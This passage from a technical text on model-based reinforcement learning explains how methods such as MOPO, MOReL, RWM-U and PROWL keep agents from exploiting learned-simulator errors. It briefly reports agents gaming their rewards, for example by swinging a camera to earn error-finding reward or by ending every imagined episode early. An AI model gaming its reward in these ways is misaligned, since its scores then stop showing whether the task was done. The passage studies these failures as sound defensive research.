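Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $\epsilon_\pi$ measures how far the policy has moved from the one that collected the data, and $\epsilon_m$ is the simulator's one-step error in the states the current policy visits. Longer rollouts reduce the part that depends on $\epsilon_\pi$, because more of the experience comes from the current policy, but they add simulator error.

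Comparing $C_{k+1}$ with $C_k$ shows that one more step helps only while $\gamma^k \epsilon_\pi$ exceeds $\epsilon_m$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon_\pi = 0.1$, the best length is 69 steps if $\epsilon_m = 0.05$, 11 steps if $\epsilon_m = 0.09$, and zero if $\epsilon_m$ is 0.1 or more. The formula is a guide to the trade-off but not a usable guarantee, because if rewards go up to 1, the largest possible return is 100, while the correction in the 69-step case is about 1,690.

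Very short rollouts did surprisingly well in the experiments. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule lengthened rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, but single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, even though the simulator was still accurate enough at that length, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate for effective learning. For the trained Hopper policy, returns in the learned simulator closely matched those in the target setting. In the other tasks, the learned simulator tended to underestimate the real return, whereas exploitation would lead it to overestimate.

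The target setting in these tests was MuJoCo, where the agent kept collecting data. Even a one-step rollout can contain an error that increases the agent's reward, such as a passage through a wall, and only new data from the target setting would correct it.

Later work kept the short rollouts and changed where they start or stop. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adapts their length to an estimate of where the model is reliable. Dreamer 4 (2025) and WoVR (2026) start imagined rollouts from recorded moments.

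### Reducing the reward where the simulator is uncertain

For agents that can't return to the target setting, the usual remedy is to make uncertain predictions less rewarding. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replace the simulated reward $r$ with

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

where $u$ estimates the simulator's error for action $a$ in state $s$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The hypothetical figures below show how the choice of $\lambda$ can decide what a walking robot learns. The simulator wrongly rewards leaning far forward, which would make the real robot fall. It has seen plenty of standing and a fair amount of walking.

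| Behaviour | Simulated reward per step | Uncertainty $u$ | Reward with $\lambda=0.5$ | Reward with $\lambda=1$ | Reward with $\lambda=2$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Leaning far forward | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.2 | −1.6 |
| Walking | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Standing still | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Training favours the fall with $\lambda = 0.5$ and walking with $\lambda = 1$. With $\lambda = 2$, the robot gets the most reward by standing still.

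Yu and colleagues prove that the penalised return never exceeds the real one if $u$ is at least as large as the simulator's true error everywhere and $\lambda$ is large enough. For rewards up to 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, their general formula gives $\lambda = 99$. A 1% error in the predicted probabilities would then reduce the reward by 0.99 per step, nearly the maximum reward, so in practice people choose $\lambda$ by trying different values.

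Nobody knows the simulator's true error, so the original method uses a rough substitute. Yu and colleagues trained several networks, each of which predicts an average outcome and a spread around it, and took the largest predicted spread as $u$. This doesn't measure disagreement between the networks, so the penalty can be small even when they predict different outcomes, as long as each predicts a small spread. Later versions often use disagreement instead, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes it as the typical choice in 2026.

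The penalty helped most when the agent had to do something that the recordings didn't show. In one test, the recordings showed a half-cheetah running, and the new reward was for jumping. MBPO, which has no penalty, scored 2,971 on average, and MOPO, which has one, scored 4,017. The best recorded attempt scored 1,809. In another test, the recordings showed a simulated four-legged robot running straight, and the agent had to make it run at an angle. MBPO scored 14 and MOPO scored 2,531.

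On 12 standard tests, MOPO beat MBPO in 11, though often by less than the variation between training runs. The remaining test used Hopper recordings from a mix of skilled and less skilled policies, and there MOPO scored 24, MBPO 56 and plain imitation 112. A penalty can't make up for a simulator that is poor throughout, and imitation doesn't need one.

### Ending the rollout at the edge of the recordings

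Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, use a cut-off. They train four networks on the same recordings, starting from different random weights, and measure the largest disagreement between any two predictions:

$$\mathrm{disc}(s,a) = \max_{i,j}\, \lVert f_i(s,a) - f_j(s,a)\rVert$$

where $f_i(s,a)$ is the next state that network $i$ predicts. If the disagreement is above a threshold, the system treats the situation as unknown. The rollout then moves to an artificial state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and where every step brings a large negative reward.

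Suppose the four networks predict that a robot's body will be 0.50, 0.52, 0.49 and 0.51 metres above the ground. The largest disagreement is 0.03 metres, so with a threshold of 0.1 metres the rollout continues. If they instead predict 0.50, 0.31, 0.44 and 0.12 metres, the largest disagreement is 0.38 metres and the rollout halts.

Kidambi and colleagues compared MOReL with training in a learned simulator without any protection. On three of four simulated robots, the unprotected policy's real return could fall quickly after a few hundred updates, while MOReL's rose almost steadily. The return in MOReL's pessimistic simulator never greatly exceeded the real one, so the training score was a fairly reliable guide to real performance.

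Yu and colleagues argue that their gradual penalty has an advantage over a cut-off because it lets a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states. The published scores don't support a general preference for either method. In Kidambi and colleagues' comparison on the 12 standard tests, MOReL averaged 64 and MOPO 37, but MOPO scored higher on every half-cheetah test, by a small margin on one.

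Neither approach can supply information that the recordings lack. MOReL scored 3,642 on Hopper with recordings from a partly trained policy and 2,354 with recordings from a random one. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any method that learns only from recordings falls short of the best policy by an amount that grows with the share of time that policy spends outside the recorded situations.

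*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses a cut-off. It ends a rollout at an unreliable prediction and gives no further reward, instead of adding a large negative one. This is safe when ordinary rewards are positive, but when they are negative, a policy can avoid them by stopping early. One of Singh's policies learned to end every imagined episode immediately.

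### The penalty on a walking robot

*Offline Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) applied MOPO's formula in the method later known as RWM-U, whose released model Singh audited. The method uses the variance among the model's five predictions as $u$. In the paper's tests, $\lambda$ of 0.5 or less produced high imagined rewards, but the robots collided with things or couldn't walk. With $\lambda = 1$ the robot walked. At 2 or more, it often stood in place or made only small movements.

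As with the temperature in the *Doom* experiments, the simulated score was a poor guide to the best setting. The imagined reward was highest for the weakest penalties, so choosing $\lambda$ by that score would have led to a policy that fails. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the weight needs careful tuning, perhaps separately for each task.

They also trained a policy on about an hour of data from the physical robot, without using a physics engine at any stage, and ran it on that robot. They attribute the reasonable result largely to the recordings, which came from a skilled policy and contained no falls or collisions. The simulator then has to be accurate only within a narrow range, as long as the penalty keeps the new policy there.

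Disagreement among the networks is a useful warning, but they can also agree on a wrong prediction. Networks that all learned from recordings without a fall may agree that the robot never falls. In Singh's audit, disagreement greatly understated the size of the released model's errors.

### Discounting experience with overlapping parts

When the error in a hand-built simulator can be measured, its designer doesn't have to guess where the simulator is wrong. In 2023, Tang and colleagues could measure how far a peg sank into the side of a hole, because the engine stored the exact position of both parts. They discarded attempts with deep overlap, a cut-off like MOReL's, and reduced the reward for the rest, a penalty like MOPO's, but they used a measured error instead of an estimated one. If the reward fell linearly to zero at the 1-millimetre limit, an insertion with 0.2 millimetres of overlap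 would keep 80% of its reward and one with 0.9 millimetres would keep 10%.

Neither correction was enough alone, plausibly because a penalty still rewards some attempts that depend on deep overlap, and a cut-off treats an insertion with 0.9 millimetres of overlap the same as a clean one. Both corrections also depend on measuring overlap, so they would not fix a wrong friction coefficient, which leaves no overlap to detect.

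### Searching for a simulator's failures

Engineers can also look for the simulator's errors and correct them, instead of keeping the agent away from them. *PROWL* (Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) does this for a learned simulator of *Minecraft*. It trains an agent whose only goal is to find action sequences that the simulator predicts badly.

The simulator is a video model with about 1.3 billion weights, which first learned from recordings of people looking for caves. The search then repeats these steps:

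1. The searching agent plays the real game. It starts as a copy of a policy that imitates human players.
2. The simulator receives the opening frames and the agent's actions, and predicts the frames that follow.
3. The system compares the prediction with what happened in the game. Its score rises with errors in the picture and errors in the motion, and it also takes account of whether the simulator is improving on that sequence.
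4. Reinforcement learning rewards the agent for high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from human-like play.
5. The system stores the sequences and gives priority to those that the simulator still gets wrong. It then trains the simulator on an even mixture of these and the original recordings.

The penalty for unusual play was essential. When it was weak, the agent exploited its reward by swinging the camera around rapidly, which reliably produced bad predictions but did little to improve the simulator. Stronger penalties suppressed this behaviour, and the agent then found 27 combinations of actions that appeared neither in the human recordings nor in the imitating policy's play.

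Güzel and colleagues tested the simulator on 300 clips from three tasks that it had not trained on. They compared it with a version that received the same amount of extra training on play by the imitating policy, without a search for errors. Ordinary extra training reduced the error in predicted motion from 28.2 to 25.6, and PROWL reduced it to 24.6, so most of the improvement came from training on more play. PROWL's advantage over ordinary extra training was about 4% across all clips and about 7% on the tenth that the original simulator had predicted worst.

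These differences are small, and each configuration had only one training run, so some of them may be chance. The experiments also covered only *Minecraft*, and no policy was then trained on a task in the improved simulator. PROWL searches for wrong predictions, whether or not they would increase an agent's reward. A simulator could therefore improve on average and still have an error that lets an agent earn a reward without doing the task.

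The method also requires checks in the target setting. These are easy to run when the target is a video game, but on a physical robot, an agent that seeks out surprising events would spend its time in the situations most likely to break something.

### Varying or simplifying the simulator

Randomised simulation changes features such as lighting, textures, friction and mass between attempts, so that a policy can't rely on any one setting. It removes only the cues that people think to vary, and varying a feature too little may not be enough to stop a policy relying on it, as in the mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues. Muratore and colleagues' policies transferred better after training on varied physics, but the researchers had chosen which parameters to vary and how widely.

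Leaving a detail out of the simulator also stops a policy from exploiting it. *Rethinking Sim2Real* (Truong, Rudolph and colleagues, 2022) compared detailed and crude simulation for four-legged robots that navigate by camera. The detailed version computed the physics of the moving robot, while the crude version moved the robot's body at the speed the navigation policy requested. The study used two simulators and three types of robot, and also tested policies in the real world. The crude version produced better navigation.

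Truong and colleagues give two reasons: detailed physics ran slowly, so the policy got much less practice, and the policy overfitted to inaccuracies in that physics. They found that a simple model of the robot's motion, fitted to measurements from the real robot, could improve learning. Faster computers would allow more practice in a detailed simulator, but if the simulator were slightly wrong, the policy would also have more opportunity to learn its errors.

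The result probably depends on how the work is divided between the policy and the controller. The navigation policy chose only where to go and how fast, and a separate controller moved the legs, so the policy had little need for the physics of each footstep. A policy that pushes a peg into a hole has to respond to contact directly. Tang and colleagues couldn't leave contact out of their simulator, so they had to measure where the simulated contact was wrong.
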